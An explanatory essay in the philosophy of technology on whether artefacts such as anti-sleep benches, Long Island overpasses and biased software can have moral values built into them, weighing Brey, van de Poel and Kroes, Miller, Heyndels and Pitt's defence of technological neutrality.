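# What It Means for a Technology to Have an Embedded Value

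## What is being claimed when someone says a technology has a value built into it?

In the philosophy of technology, an embedded value (also called an "embodied" or "built-in" value) is one that belongs to an artefact itself and not only to the people who make or use it. Philosophers disagree about whether artefacts have such values. If they do, ethicists can assess a bridge or a computer program itself, as well as what people do with it.

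Public benches are a clear example. Many have armrests or dividers that leave room to sit but not to lie down. In *A Classification Scheme for Hostile Design*, Rosenberger (2023) calls them "anti-sleep benches" and counts them among the main examples of design that shuts vulnerable people out of public space. In early 2018, the artist Stuart Semple noticed that old benches in his home town of Bournemouth, England, had new bars to keep rough sleepers off, and he campaigned to make the council remove them (Design Week, *Hostile design is still a problem in our public spaces*).

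Someone who says that a bench with bars that prevent sleeping has a value built in is claiming that the bench itself, and not only the council that bought it, works against homeless people. The bars prevent sleep even when no official is nearby, and they would still do so if every councillor who approved them had left office. "Works against" here describes the bench's effect and doesn't imply that the bench dislikes anyone.

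The claim has a causal part, that the bars on the bench make lying down difficult, and a moral part, that it is unjust to stop homeless people from lying down. Rosenberger acknowledges that calling a design hostile is an accusation, since a fence at a cliff edge also stops people from doing something and nobody condemns the fence. A resident who thinks the council was right to keep its benches for sitters accepts the causal part but rejects the moral one, so the disagreement is about justice. The separate philosophical dispute is about whether the injustice lies in the bench or only in the decision to install it, and two people who both find the bars unjust can still disagree about that.

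### Artefacts, values and norms

An artefact is an object or system, including software, that people have made to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* excludes by-products, such as a carpenter's sawdust, from technical artefacts because their makers have no purpose for them.

A value is a general quality or condition that people find good. Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, gives the example of justice, an ideal condition in which everyone receives fair treatment and due reward. The actual world can match this ideal to a greater or lesser degree. A disvalue, such as injustice, is a general quality that people find bad. Moral values, such as privacy and honesty, are ideals about how people should behave and organise their society. Beauty and efficiency are nonmoral values.

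Norms are rules that forbid, require or permit something. A value is often the reason for a norm, as privacy is for the rule against passing on personal information without consent. Brey holds that artefacts can have norms built in too. A web browser that refuses cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, enforces the norm that websites should not collect information about their users, and so it also promotes privacy. Similarly, the bench enforces, without a police officer, a rule against lying down that some cities also write into law.

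Brey defines an embedded value as a built-in tendency of an artefact to promote or harm the realisation of some value. A tendency here is a lasting feature that makes a result more likely under stated conditions, even if the result never occurs. For example, harm to privacy is an embedded disvalue of software that leaks personal data.

Having an embedded value is different from being valuable. *A* value is something like justice or safety, while value without the article means worth. A rare stamp is worth a lot, but its rarity does not build a value such as justice or safety into it. Van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can Technology Embody Values?*, a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, give the examples of a rare car from the 1920s and the guillotine that killed Louis XVI. Both may be precious, but not because of any features that somebody designed into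 them. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, explains the stamp differently, arguing that rarity is not a physical property. Van de Poel and Kroes's explanation seems safer, because an artefact's purpose is not a purely physical property either, yet it is plainly relevant to which values the artefact might have.

### Four kinds of value

Van de Poel and Kroes then combine two distinctions to identify the kind of value in dispute. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. Its value is intrinsic if it depends on the thing alone, and extrinsic if it depends on how the thing is related to other things.

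Philosophers have often treated the value a thing has "in itself" and the value it has "for its own sake" as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) still uses the two phrases interchangeably to introduce intrinsic value. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) argued that they differ in meaning, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) counts her among several philosophers who hold that some final values, those a thing has for its own sake, are not intrinsic.

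A test from the philosopher G. E. Moore helps distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic value. If an object's value is intrinsic, anything exactly like the object must have that value to the same degree in all circumstances. The value of a mother's wedding ring fails this test, because an atom-for-atom copy would not be the ring she wore. Yet her child may treasure the original for its own sake, so its value looks both final and extrinsic.

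| | Intrinsic: depends on the thing alone | Extrinsic: depends on its relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Final: for its own sake** | A good will, in Kant's ethics | A mother's wedding ring |
| **Instrumental: as a means** | Doubtful; perhaps a diamond's usefulness for cutting, if hardness alone explains it | A door key, which is useful only because a lock exists that it fits |

The lower left cell, for value that is both instrumental and intrinsic, may well be empty. Moore thought that a means gets its value from whatever it is a means to. Because that lies outside the means itself, no instrumental value can be intrinsic on that view. Van de Poel and Kroes leave open whether all four combinations make sense.

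Van de Poel and Kroes reach extrinsic final value by elimination. They first rule out instrumental value, because people who think technology is neutral already accept that hammers are useful. They also argue, more ambitiously, that instrumental value is not really value. If something is valuable, they reason, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for instance by protecting, admiring or using it. A knife's usefulness for cutting gives people no reason to use it unless they want to cut something, and on the view van de Poel and Kroes adopt, merely wanting to do something is not a reason to do it. So usefulness does not provide reasons in the way value should. Many readers will resist this argument, because usefulness seems a perfectly good kind of worth, but the elimination does not depend on it, since both sides already accept that technology can be useful.

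They next rule out intrinsic final value. On their account, an artefact is a physical object together with a function, and the function depends on human intentions. A lump of steel is a hammer only in relation to people who mean it for hammering. If the steel had a value that depended on no relation, it would have that value as a lump of steel and not as a hammer. Denying that artefacts have such value is therefore close to a truism, and it tells us little about technology.

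That leaves extrinsic final value. Van de Poel and Kroes narrow it further, to value that rests on an artefact's designed features, which excludes the ring and the guillotine. The question is then whether such features can ever give an artefact moral value for its own sake. Philosophers also disagree about whether extrinsic final value exists at all. The stock examples are Abraham Lincoln's pen, a dress of Princess Diana's and a mink coat. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of them can have final value. If he is right, anyone who relies on the category needs better examples.

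Brey's definition avoids this difficulty because software can tend to promote privacy without being valuable for its own sake. Both accounts treat the values in question as relational. Miller gives the example of a gun adrift in outer space, which has no value or disvalue there because it is outside any human context. Miller points out that this example does not establish neutrality, although some people think it does. It leaves open whether, in a human context, the value lies in the artefact or only in the context around it.

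### The neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis is the claim that artefacts have no moral values and that only their uses are good or bad. The standard example is a hammer. Brey notes that people can use one to drive nails, but also to kill someone, flatten dough, hold down a pile of paper or conduct electricity. These uses have very different effects, and it is hard to find an effect they all share, so it is natural to conclude that whatever is good or bad about them comes from the person holding the hammer.

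According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral, although Joseph Pitt has defended it at length. Those who reject it make different claims. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* holds that technology is always value-laden, because design consists of decisions and people base decisions on what they value. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, hold that no large-scale technology is neutral, because each one makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. Van de Poel and Kroes need only the modest claim that *some* artefacts can have moral values.

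The modest claim is the best one to test. The argument from design decisions shows that values influenced how a thing was made, but not that the thing itself has them. A locksmith may choose a cheap metal out of thrift without building thrift into the lock. Gabriel and Ghazavi's argument comes closer because it concerns effects, but a change in the likelihood of outcomes amounts to an embedded value only if a further criterion connects the two. The modest claim is enough for the bench, which might not be neutral even if the hammer were entirely so.

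Some philosophers go much further and treat artefacts as moral agents. The French sociologist Bruno Latour suggested that human and technological agency are symmetrical, reasoning that anything that makes a difference to a system is an agent. The idea of embedded values does not require this. Brey says that computer systems can have values built in without performing moral actions, deserving praise or blame, or bearing responsibility. Kroes and Verbeek likewise present embodied values as a separate way of giving artefacts moral significance, without any claim about agency, though they still find it "rather revolutionary". They also describe a more traditional position, on which only acts and agents are open to moral judgement, so calling a gun neutral is as confused as calling it wicked.

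So a critic can say that the bench has a disvalue built in and still hold people responsible for it. Rosenberger assigns responsibility to designers, manufacturers, retailers, park planners and city officials, and allows that an object can have a hostile effect that none of them intended. A passer-by who has never needed to sleep outdoors may not notice that the armrest stops people from lying down.

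### From Winner to value sensitive design

Suspicion of machines as such is very old. Kroes and Verbeek retell a Chinese story, more than two thousand years old, about a gardener who carries water up from a well in his arms to water his vegetables. A traveller recommends a lever that would do the work with little effort. The gardener knows about such devices but is ashamed to use them, because he says that whoever uses a machine comes to have "a machine heart". He objects to the lever itself, not to its purpose of watering vegetables.

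The modern claim grew out of science and technology studies, the field that investigates how technology and society shape each other. In the 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artefacts can have political consequences of their own. His most famous example is the low overpasses on the roads to Long Island's beaches. Latour added in 1992 that artefacts impose constraints on the world around them. Neither claim was yet about moral values. Brey credits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum with first formulating, in 1998, an approach to computer ethics that looks for values in the systems themselves, apart from particular uses. In 1996, she and the computer scientist Batya Friedman had defined biased computer systems as those that systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain people. One of their examples is a database for matching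 organ donors with patients, which favours the patients shown on the first screen because screen size limits how many can appear at once.

Friedman later developed value sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into technology. It uses a broad working definition of a value, "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. Gabriel and Ghazavi date the approach to the early 1990s, so it developed alongside the philosophical idea.

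Brey describes the method as three investigations that designers carry out together. In the conceptual investigation, they spell out the values at stake and identify the stakeholders, including people who are affected by the system but don't use it. In the empirical investigation, they study how people behave and what they need in the setting where the system will operate. In the technical investigation, they examine which features of the system support or hinder the values.

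Friedman and two colleagues, for example, wanted the Mozilla web browser to serve informed consent better. They first set out what consent requires, including disclosure of risks and benefits, a voluntary choice and language that the user understands. They then checked existing browsers against those conditions and found two main gaps. Users needed a better general understanding of what cookies do and a way to manage them without constant interruption. The team designed features to fill these gaps and added them to Mozilla.

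*Designing for Values* teaches a related technique, the value hierarchy, for turning an abstract value into specifications. For a bridge, safety becomes the principle that the bridge must hold five times its expected load, and engineers then choose parts that meet it. Several designs could satisfy the same principle, so the value guides the engineers' choices without fixing every detail.

Value sensitive design has known weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that good design cannot guarantee good results, because operation, maintenance and use also matter. Brey raises a harder problem, which is that designers using the method must balance what stakeholders want while also treating certain moral values as binding regardless of what anyone wants. Suppose nearly everyone consulted about a new bench wants it to have bars, except for a few rough sleepers. Brey finds that the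 method offers no principled way to resolve this kind of conflict.

Van de Poel and Kroes argue that if artefacts cannot embody moral values, then value sensitive design rests on a false assumption. That may overstate the practical danger, since someone who thinks technology is neutral could still welcome a browser that helps people make informed choices, and attribute the benefit to its use. But a designer who claims to have built consent *into* the browser needs to explain what would make that claim true, and as late as 2009 Brey wrote that the meaning of such claims "remains somewhat vague".

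## Why has the notion stayed unclear?

Brey ended his 2009 chapter by asking for more conceptual work on embedded values, especially on how they relate to an artefact's material features and its context of use. Twelve years later, Miller still found it unclear whether talk of values in technology was more than a figure of speech. The notion has stayed unclear partly because "vague", the word Brey chose, can cover several different faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

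### Four faults

"Embedded value" is vague in the strict philosophical sense that it has no sharp cut-off. "Bald" is vague in the same way, because no particular number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Brey attributes an embedded value to an artefact only where a result occurs across its normal uses, and "normal" has no exact boundary. A browser extension that blocks trackers on nearly every website clearly supports privacy, and one that blocks them on two sites in a hundred hardly does, but nobody can name the percentage at which support begins. This vagueness does little harm, because people can still classify the clear cases, and a regulator who needs a line can draw one.

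Ambiguity is more serious, because an ambiguous phrase has several distinct meanings and defining one precisely doesn't clarify the others. "The values of this browser" could refer to what its makers care about or to what the browser does for its users. These can differ, since a programmer who cares deeply about privacy can still write a browser that leaks data. *About VSD*, an introduction to value sensitive design, distinguishes designers' values, values the technology explicitly supports, and stakeholders' values.

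The word "value" is ambiguous. Pitt, who defends the neutrality of technology, defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, objects that a value is the thing people endorse, such as fairness, not the endorsement. A bench cannot endorse anything, so on Pitt's definition we know without examining it that it has no values, while Heyndels's definition leaves open whether it has any.

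A claim can also depend on a context that the speaker leaves out, as Brey shows by adapting Winner's overpass example. An overpass 180 centimetres high blocks any taller vehicle, wherever it stands. If it crosses the main road from a city to an island, and the cars there are lower than 180 centimetres but the buses are higher, it keeps buses off the island. If most black residents travel by bus and most white residents own cars, it also makes the island harder for black residents to reach than for white residents. The overpass itself is the same in each case, so the claim "This overpass is unjust" is incomplete until the speaker says where it stands and how different groups travel. Miller adds that the speaker needs an evaluation system, meaning some ranking of states of affairs as better or worse.

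Finally, the word for the value may lack a definition. The Delft Design for Values Institute (2018), reporting on a lecture by van de Poel, asks whether privacy is control over one's personal data or the hiddenness of certain parts of one's life. Suppose a photo service shows its customers everything it stores about them and deletes any of it on request, but its staff can look at the pictures until they are deleted. The service does well if privacy means control and badly if it means hiddenness, so two reviewers who agree on every fact about the service could still reach opposite verdicts.

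*Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) discusses a higher-stakes case, control over autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have direct control over it, which requires some ability to influence the system causally. An autonomous weapon excludes such influence by design, so on this view nobody can be responsible for what it destroys. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes a different conception, on which a commander has control if the outcome tracks the commander's orders. This means that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave a certain order and would not occur otherwise. An autonomous weapon could meet that condition. The two conceptions therefore give incompatible requirements to engineers who want to build responsibility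 into a weapon.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's remedy is to ask what purpose a concept should serve in the context and then choose the conception that serves it best. This works if people agree about the purpose, but those who disagree about what privacy is for will argue about that instead. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of value some of these words name. In *Embodying Values in Technology* (2008), Flanagan, Howe and colleagues list safety as an instrumental value, alongside efficiency and ease of use, whereas van de Poel and Kroes treat safety from flooding as a final value.

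### Four senses of "built in"

Of these faults, ambiguity probably does the most damage to the debate about embedded values, because it can make people who are discussing different things believe that they disagree. Someone who says that an artefact has a value built in may mean any of the following:

- The artefact promotes the value, or harms it. Software that leaks personal data harms privacy, whatever its programmers wanted.
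- Designers made the artefact to serve the value. A lifeboat that has never touched the water still has safety as its purpose.
- The artefact expresses or symbolises the value, as a courthouse does with a statue of Justice over its door.
- The artefact contains a representation of the value. A scheduling program in a hospital might compute a fairness score for each waiting list and use it to choose the next patient.

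Well before Brey complained of vagueness, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson distinguished four meanings of "embedded values" in a 1997 article on whether the internet is a democratic technology. Moss (2001), in discussion questions for a student seminar, gives her labels for the four as moral or metaphysical, support, material, and expressive.

An artefact can have an embedded value in one sense but not another. Brey points out that embedded values need not reflect the designers' values. Some come from technical limits, as in the organ-donor database, and designers can also build in their own prejudices without noticing. In those cases the artefact harms a value although nobody designed it to.

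Designers move between the senses. In *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming*, Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2005) describe their work on RAPUNSEL, an online game that teaches middle-school girls to program. Players write Java code to make their characters dance. The team wanted the game to support cooperation, so it let players carry pieces of code in virtual notebooks and share them. A player earned several points whenever someone else looked at her code and many more when someone borrowed it.

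Flanagan and her co-authors write that a game's reward system is closely tied to the values it expresses, and that RAPUNSEL's scoring motivates cooperation. Both claims may be true, but they need different evidence. Anyone who reads the scoring rules can see that sharing counts as success in the game. To learn whether the girls help one another or just trade code for points, someone has to observe them playing. The team's method includes a stage for this, called verification, in which designers use tests, interviews and surveys to check whether they have achieved the values they intended.

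### The causal and the expressive conception

Brey defines an embedded value as a tendency to promote or harm a value. He calls this account "causalist" because it rests on an artefact's capacity to affect its surroundings. Investigators can test the causal part of a claim about an embedded value, for example by checking whether a program sends personal data to third parties.

On the expressive conception, which Brey finds in Johnson's article and in the 2008 chapter by Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum, an artefact has a built-in value if it contains symbolic meanings that refer to that value. For example, a brand of computer may symbolise status and success, and the characters and events in a computer game may reveal racial prejudice. These values belong to the designers or users, and an artefact can express them without helping to realise them.

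Suppose that in a crime game every thief is black and every detective is white. A critic can find prejudice in its images and story without studying any players. Suppose also that researchers compare players with similar people who have never played, and find no difference in how the two groups think about black people or treat them. The game still has a built-in disvalue on the expressive conception, but on the causal conception it does not have the disvalue of spreading prejudice. It may have a different causal disvalue, because black players may find it insulting. A causalist would therefore have to check for effects like insult, as well as changes in players' attitudes, before concluding that the game has no built-in disvalue.

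Brey accepts that a game that expresses certain values might lead people to adopt them, and so help to bring those values about. He leaves open whether this happens often. Content can be ideological without persuading anyone, but Belman, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2011) pass over this difference when they describe the 2008 chapter as exploring how designers can build "ideological and/or ethical and/or persuasive content" into their work.

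Conversely, a technology can harm a value without containing any pictures, slogans or characters. One of Brey's examples of bias is loan software that gives negative recommendations for applicants with ethnic surnames. Such software harms justice every time a bank relies on it.

Miller considers the objection that expressed values belong only to a message, not to the object that carries it. On this view, a "danger" sign is a neutral metal plate with a safety message on it, and a sexist video game is sexist content on a neutral computer. Miller replies that content and carrier can't be sharply separated, because letters need paint and data need a physical drive. This reply seems too weak, because the same game can run on many machines, and it would be odd to call all of them sexist. A better answer is that the game is itself an artefact, with images and a story that designers made, so it can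 be sexist even if the computer running it is neutral.

People read the same object differently, which is a harder problem for the expressive conception. Pitt asks whose values the football stadium at Virginia Tech is supposed to have. The university's president may see prestige in it, the players a step towards a professional career, and the students everything that is good about the university. Miller answers by comparing values to social facts. A piece of paper, for example, is a five-dollar bill even if some people do not believe it is. The comparison suits a national flag, whose meaning is widely shared, better than it suits the stadium, because no single reading of the stadium is as widely shared.

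### What has the value?

Even people who agree on a sense of "embedded value" can disagree about which thing has the value. "The overpass" may refer to a type of structure or to one specimen. Overpasses in general do not keep anyone from a beach, though a particular low one might. Miller credits Winner with the point that the features giving an artefact its values may belong to the whole type or only to certain specimens.

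The bearer of the value might also be an object together with its use plan, a description of how to use it to reach a goal. A small microphone with a radio transmitter is a baby monitor under one plan and a listening device for spies under another. Someone who says the monitor has safety built in probably means the device and the plan together, since the spies' device could have identical circuitry.

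Heyndels traces much of the dispute over neutrality to different assumptions about what an artefact is. If an artefact is only a physical object, a complete description of it will mention concrete and steel but no values. Heyndels, like van de Poel and Kroes, counts the function as part of the artefact, so he considers this description incomplete. He also notes that "technology" can refer to a whole system of equipment and people, which others call a sociotechnical system.

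Whether we consider the artefact alone or the whole system affects where we locate the bias of the organ-donor database that favours patients on the first screen. It favours them only if staff tend to stop reading there, so a hospital could remove the bias by making staff look at every screen, without changing the software. It is therefore at least as natural to attribute the bias to the database and the staff's habits together. Miller confines his argument to material artefacts, which makes it more precise but excludes some of the cases that critics care about most.

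In his 1980 essay, Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He argued that some artefacts are political because a particular design or installation settles an issue in a community. By Winner's account, the owner of a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines was fighting the union of skilled iron moulders in the 1880s, and he installed new moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped to destroy the union. Moulding iron by machine does not require anyone to break a union, so the politics lay in installing the machines at that factory during that conflict.

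Winner called other technologies inherently political, because they require a certain political order or are at least strongly compatible with one. His plainest example is the atomic bomb, which he thought people could control only through a rigid chain of command. Every atomic bomb would require this, whoever built it and for whatever reason. Supporters of solar power made the weaker claim of compatibility when they said that solar power suits a decentralised society better than nuclear power does.

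Winner also asked whether the political order a technology requires stays inside the technical system or extends to the society around it. A ship may need a captain with firm authority, but that doesn't mean its country needs a dictator. A political requirement also isn't in itself a moral value or disvalue, since strict command over atomic bombs may be undemocratic and still be better than the alternatives.

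### One sign, different verdicts

Miller holds that a flashing danger sign does not embed safety if it distracts drivers from the danger. Suppose a council puts up a sign that flashes whenever a car approaches a sharp bend at more than 50 kilometres per hour. Accidents at the bend then increase, and investigators find that drivers have been looking at the flashing light instead of the road.

| Sense | Does the sign have safety built in? | Evidence that would settle it |
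|---|---|---|
| It promotes safety | No, it harms safety | Accident records and tests with drivers |
| Designers made it for safety | Yes | Design documents and the council's reasons for buying it |
| It expresses safety | Yes, if people read it as a warning meant to protect them | How drivers and residents understand it |
| It contains a representation of safety | Yes, in a thin sense: the stored figure of 50 stands for a safe speed | The sign's software |

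Miller's verdict matches the first row, although he introduces danger signs as examples of expressive meaning. A council engineer who says the team built safety into the sign may have the second row in mind, while a resident who calls the sign a hazard is thinking of the first. They seem to contradict each other, but they may agree about everything that happened.

The answer also depends on the bearer, even if everyone keeps to the first row. The same model on a straight road might slow traffic without distracting anyone, so the engineer could defend the model while conceding that this sign is dangerous. If the council also lowered the speed limit and painted a warning on the road well before the bend, most drivers might slow down enough never to set off the light, and the whole arrangement could make the bend safer than before. The engineer and the resident really disagree only if they mean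 the same thing by "built in" and are talking about the same bearer. If one says that this sign, at this bend, makes accidents less likely and the other denies it, they can use the accident records to find out who is right.

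## Could it be that artefacts have no values at all?

The engineer and the resident both assume that a road sign can have safety built in. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, thinks artefacts have no values, or at least that saying they do tells us nothing. He defended this view in a 2014 chapter, *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, which Kroes and Verbeek placed directly before van de Poel and Kroes's argument for the opposite view. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) call it the most coherent defence of neutrality they know, but spend much of the paper arguing against it.

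### Pitt's argument

Pitt starts from his definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and he adds that this endorsement moves the person to act. A woman who values quiet streets prefers them quiet and does something about it, such as voting for a lower speed limit. Miller reconstructs the rest of the argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts have values embedded in them in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
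2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So either artefacts have no embedded values, or they have them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt doesn't argue explicitly for the first step. Miller traces it to Pitt's pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless it makes some tangible difference to people's lives. A value that nobody could ever detect would make no such difference.

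For the second step, Pitt asks his opponents to take a blueprint of one of the Long Island overpasses and point to the value. Someone might point to the arrow that marks the clearance, but that only gives a number, and the drawing contains many others, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no principled way to count one of these numbers as a human value and not the rest. He finds no values in the finished overpass either. It consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He can allow that Robert Moses, the official behind the overpasses, had racist aims, because he locates those aims in Moses's mind and not in the structure.

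An opponent could reply that values are a special kind of property that no ruler or scale can measure. G. E. Moore thought something like this about goodness. Pitt answers that the opponent still can't say where in the artefact the special property is, so the claim that artefacts have values is at best a metaphor.

Pitt also argues that if artefacts had values, there would be too many to choose from. Many people's decisions shape any artefact, and each decision reflects what somebody cares about. Users then add values of their own. He illustrates this with the Virginia Tech stadium, which some people may think goes against everything a university is for. Someone can likewise admire the F-16 fighter as beautiful engineering and hate the wars it serves. Pitt thinks picking out one of these values as the artefact's own would be arbitrary.

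The word "trivial" in the conclusion comes from an argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner, who held that scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. Miller illustrates this with a new, cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings. Builders who care most about safety will demand more proof that the method is sound than builders who care most about cost. The ceiling they cast reflects that choice, and Pitt accepts that it is value-laden in this sense. But all human decisions reflect values in the same way, so he doesn't think this makes technology special.

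Finally, Pitt worries that if a gun can be bad, the person who fired it can try to pass on some of the guilt. He insists that "You can't blame the machine." He also suspects some critics of wanting a political target. Costa and Andrade rightly object that this attacks the critics' motives. The overpasses could still be unjust even if every critic of them were looking for someone to blame.

### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

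Pitt says that he must not win by stipulation, since defining values as things that artefacts can't have would prove nothing about artefacts. Costa and Andrade argue that he does this by defining values in terms of endorsement, because only a being with a mind can endorse anything. They also find the definition circular. Preferring one state of affairs to another already means valuing it more, so the definition comes close to saying that a value is what we value.

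Miller makes the first complaint too, and instead defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition doesn't tie values to motives. As Miller points out, someone can value the beauty of mathematics without any wish to do mathematics.

Replacing the definition of values does not defeat Pitt's argument, however. Even if values are standards such as fairness, as Heyndels holds, fairness doesn't appear on the blueprint any more than Moses's endorsements do, so Pitt's opponents still have to explain how anyone could find it in an overpass.

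### Miller's reply

Miller first argues that a value can be present without being identifiable. He imagines a blind woman who loves archery and collects souvenirs of great archers. An archer may embody the excellence she admires, even though she can't recognise it in him. Miller adds that values in technology often work because people overlook them. People would have protested against a law that barred poor or black visitors from a beach, but few drivers wonder about the height of an overpass.

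Heyndels finds neither example convincing. The woman might recognise a good archer by how he talks, how steadily he draws the bow or how long he takes to shoot. Even if she couldn't, other people could. Similarly, a programmer might discover from a social network's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who can't program never will. Overlooked values are hard to identify, but Pitt's first step requires only that identifying them be possible. Heyndels seems right about this, though he adds that he isn't defending the first step, since Pitt never says who has to be able to identify the values.

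Miller's second reply is more promising, because he tries to show how people do identify values. He proposes a principle with three conditions. An artefact embodies a value if:

- a certain function is value-laden;
- the artefact needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively; and
- nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

Miller gives the example of a phone that makes its owner look more attractive in selfies, for instance by smoothing away wrinkles. He argues that if part of the phone's processor were useful only for this, the hardware would embody social and aesthetic values.

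The principle explains why the clearance on the blueprint might matter more than the depth of the roadbed. The roadbed has to be deep enough to carry traffic, but a very low overpass needs another explanation. Miller notes that Winner's inquiry began when he wondered why the overpasses were so low. People can examine a bench the same way, by asking what the bars are for.

But the result depends on what counts as "reasonable". A council could say that the bars help elderly people to stand up, and we could then conclude nothing about the bench from the principle unless someone showed that this justification was a bad one. The first condition is a bigger problem, because it assumes that functions can be value-laden. Pitt could accept that the bars are there to prevent sleeping and still say that only the people who wanted this were unjust.

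Miller intends the principle as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so an artefact that fails it may still embody a value. One of his examples is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, though nobody seems to have added a feature for that purpose. Miller thinks such failures can reveal makers' unspoken assumptions about who their customers are.

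A critic might object that Miller's method consists of wondering and reasoning, not observation. Miller replies that scientific observation needs reasoning too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report that water drops behave oddly near charged plates. This is a good answer to the demand for colours and weights, but the comparison is limited because, as Miller says himself, the theories needed to find values are moral ones. Physicists who disagreed with Thomson could run more experiments, but it is much less clear what further observation of a bench could persuade a resident who thinks the bars are fair.

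### Do lasting materials make the claim less trivial?

Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values in technology differ from values in other decisions because materials last. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but the city would now have to dig up much of it and move water pipes and cables to do so. A club that forgot disabled members when it wrote its rules could change the rules at its next meeting.

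Miller also describes a Commodore Amiga computer that, as of 2015, still controlled the air conditioning at nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. A local high-school student had programmed it in the 1980s, and the schools still occasionally called him to maintain it. A replacement would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million.

These cases show that artefacts can go on affecting people long after anyone would choose those effects, but not that the lasting thing is a value. The Amiga has outlived its era, but nobody supposes that it has a moral value, and a landslide can block a road for decades without being unjust. Durability is therefore a reply to Pitt only if artefacts have values in the first place. If they do, Miller has a good reason to think those values matter, since voters can replace a prejudiced official much more easily than a subway.

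### Heyndels's four kinds of function

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks his arguments do not undermine Pitt's position. Pitt can admit that a warning needs paint and metal and still say that the paint and metal are neutral with respect to safety. In Heyndels's view, Pitt goes wrong earlier, when he treats an artefact as a mere physical object. A car can malfunction, and there are good hammers and bad ones. A complete physical description of a broken car need not include the fact that it is broken, because "broken" means that it fails to do what it is for. To describe something as a car, we have to mention its function as well as its physical make-up.

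He then combines two distinctions. A function can be aetiological or a system function, and either kind can be intended or unintended. An aetiological function explains why a thing exists or continues to exist. For example, light switches exist because they turn lights on and off. A system function is whatever a thing contributes to a larger system, as a battery contributes to a car's ability to carry people.

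| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Aetiological: explains why the thing exists** | A Dutch sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, though nobody planned or noticed this |
| **System: contributes to a larger whole** | The dike works together with canals and pumping stations to control water | A camera that fails to follow dark-skinned faces contributes to racial inequality |

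The categories overlap, as the dike shows. Intended functions can come from users instead of designers. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but if its use for killing helps explain why manufacturers still make it, killing has become one of its functions.

Researchers already know how to identify functions like these. Historians have argued over whether Moses meant his overpasses to keep black people off the beaches, and they settle such questions, when they can, by checking documents and weighing rival explanations. Anthropologists study functions of ritual objects that the community itself hasn't noticed. Statisticians can measure whether a product works worse for some groups than for others. Heyndels argues that anyone who says functions can't be identified empirically would have to reject a good deal of respectable science.

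Heyndels then moves from functions to values. Because intentions can be morally good or bad, he argues, an artefact embodies a moral value if its designers' intended function was good and most of its intended uses are too, and a disvalue if both are bad. The dike embodies a moral value because the Dutch built it to protect people and use it for that. When nobody intended the harm, as with the camera, Heyndels suggests that the artefact goes against the value of fairness by contributing to inequality.

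### Answering Pitt or changing the subject?

Heyndels does answer the blueprint challenge. Nothing on the drawing of a corkscrew is labelled "opens bottles", and that function has no weight or colour, but nobody concludes that corkscrews have no function. If Pitt's test rules out functions as well as values, it is too strict.

The move from functions to values is weaker. Researchers could identify the bars' function by reading in the council's minutes that it bought them to stop people sleeping on the benches, and then counting how many people still sleep there. To call that function a *disvalue*, they would also have to judge that it is wrong to keep homeless people off benches, which they could not learn from the minutes or the count. Pitt could add that any bad intention belonged to the council. Heyndels comes close to agreeing, since he writes that the moral values of artefacts ultimately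 derive from human intentional action or from people's culpable lack of awareness.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an artefact's function belongs to it. Heyndels seems right that it does, because a description that leaves out what a hammer is for doesn't really describe a hammer. But he has shown only that functions belong to artefacts and that people judge those functions by their own values.

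Costa and Andrade doubt that Pitt would accept Heyndels's argument, and they offer a shorter one. They say people can judge an artefact by its goal and the way it works, without finding any value in it. In their view, a weapon of mass destruction is wrong because of what it is for. They allow that Pitt may be right that artefacts don't embody values, but they accuse him of assuming that moral judgement can only be about values.

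Their distinction between use and function also helps with the problem of too many values. A man can throw a chair in a fight or pull it out for his companion at dinner, but its function is still to be sat on. Similarly, one engineer may have worked on the F-16 for the salary and another for love of flying, but the aircraft is what it is because of its function as a fighter, not because of either motive. The stadium is a harder case because its function is to hold football matches, which nobody thinks is morally good or bad in itself.

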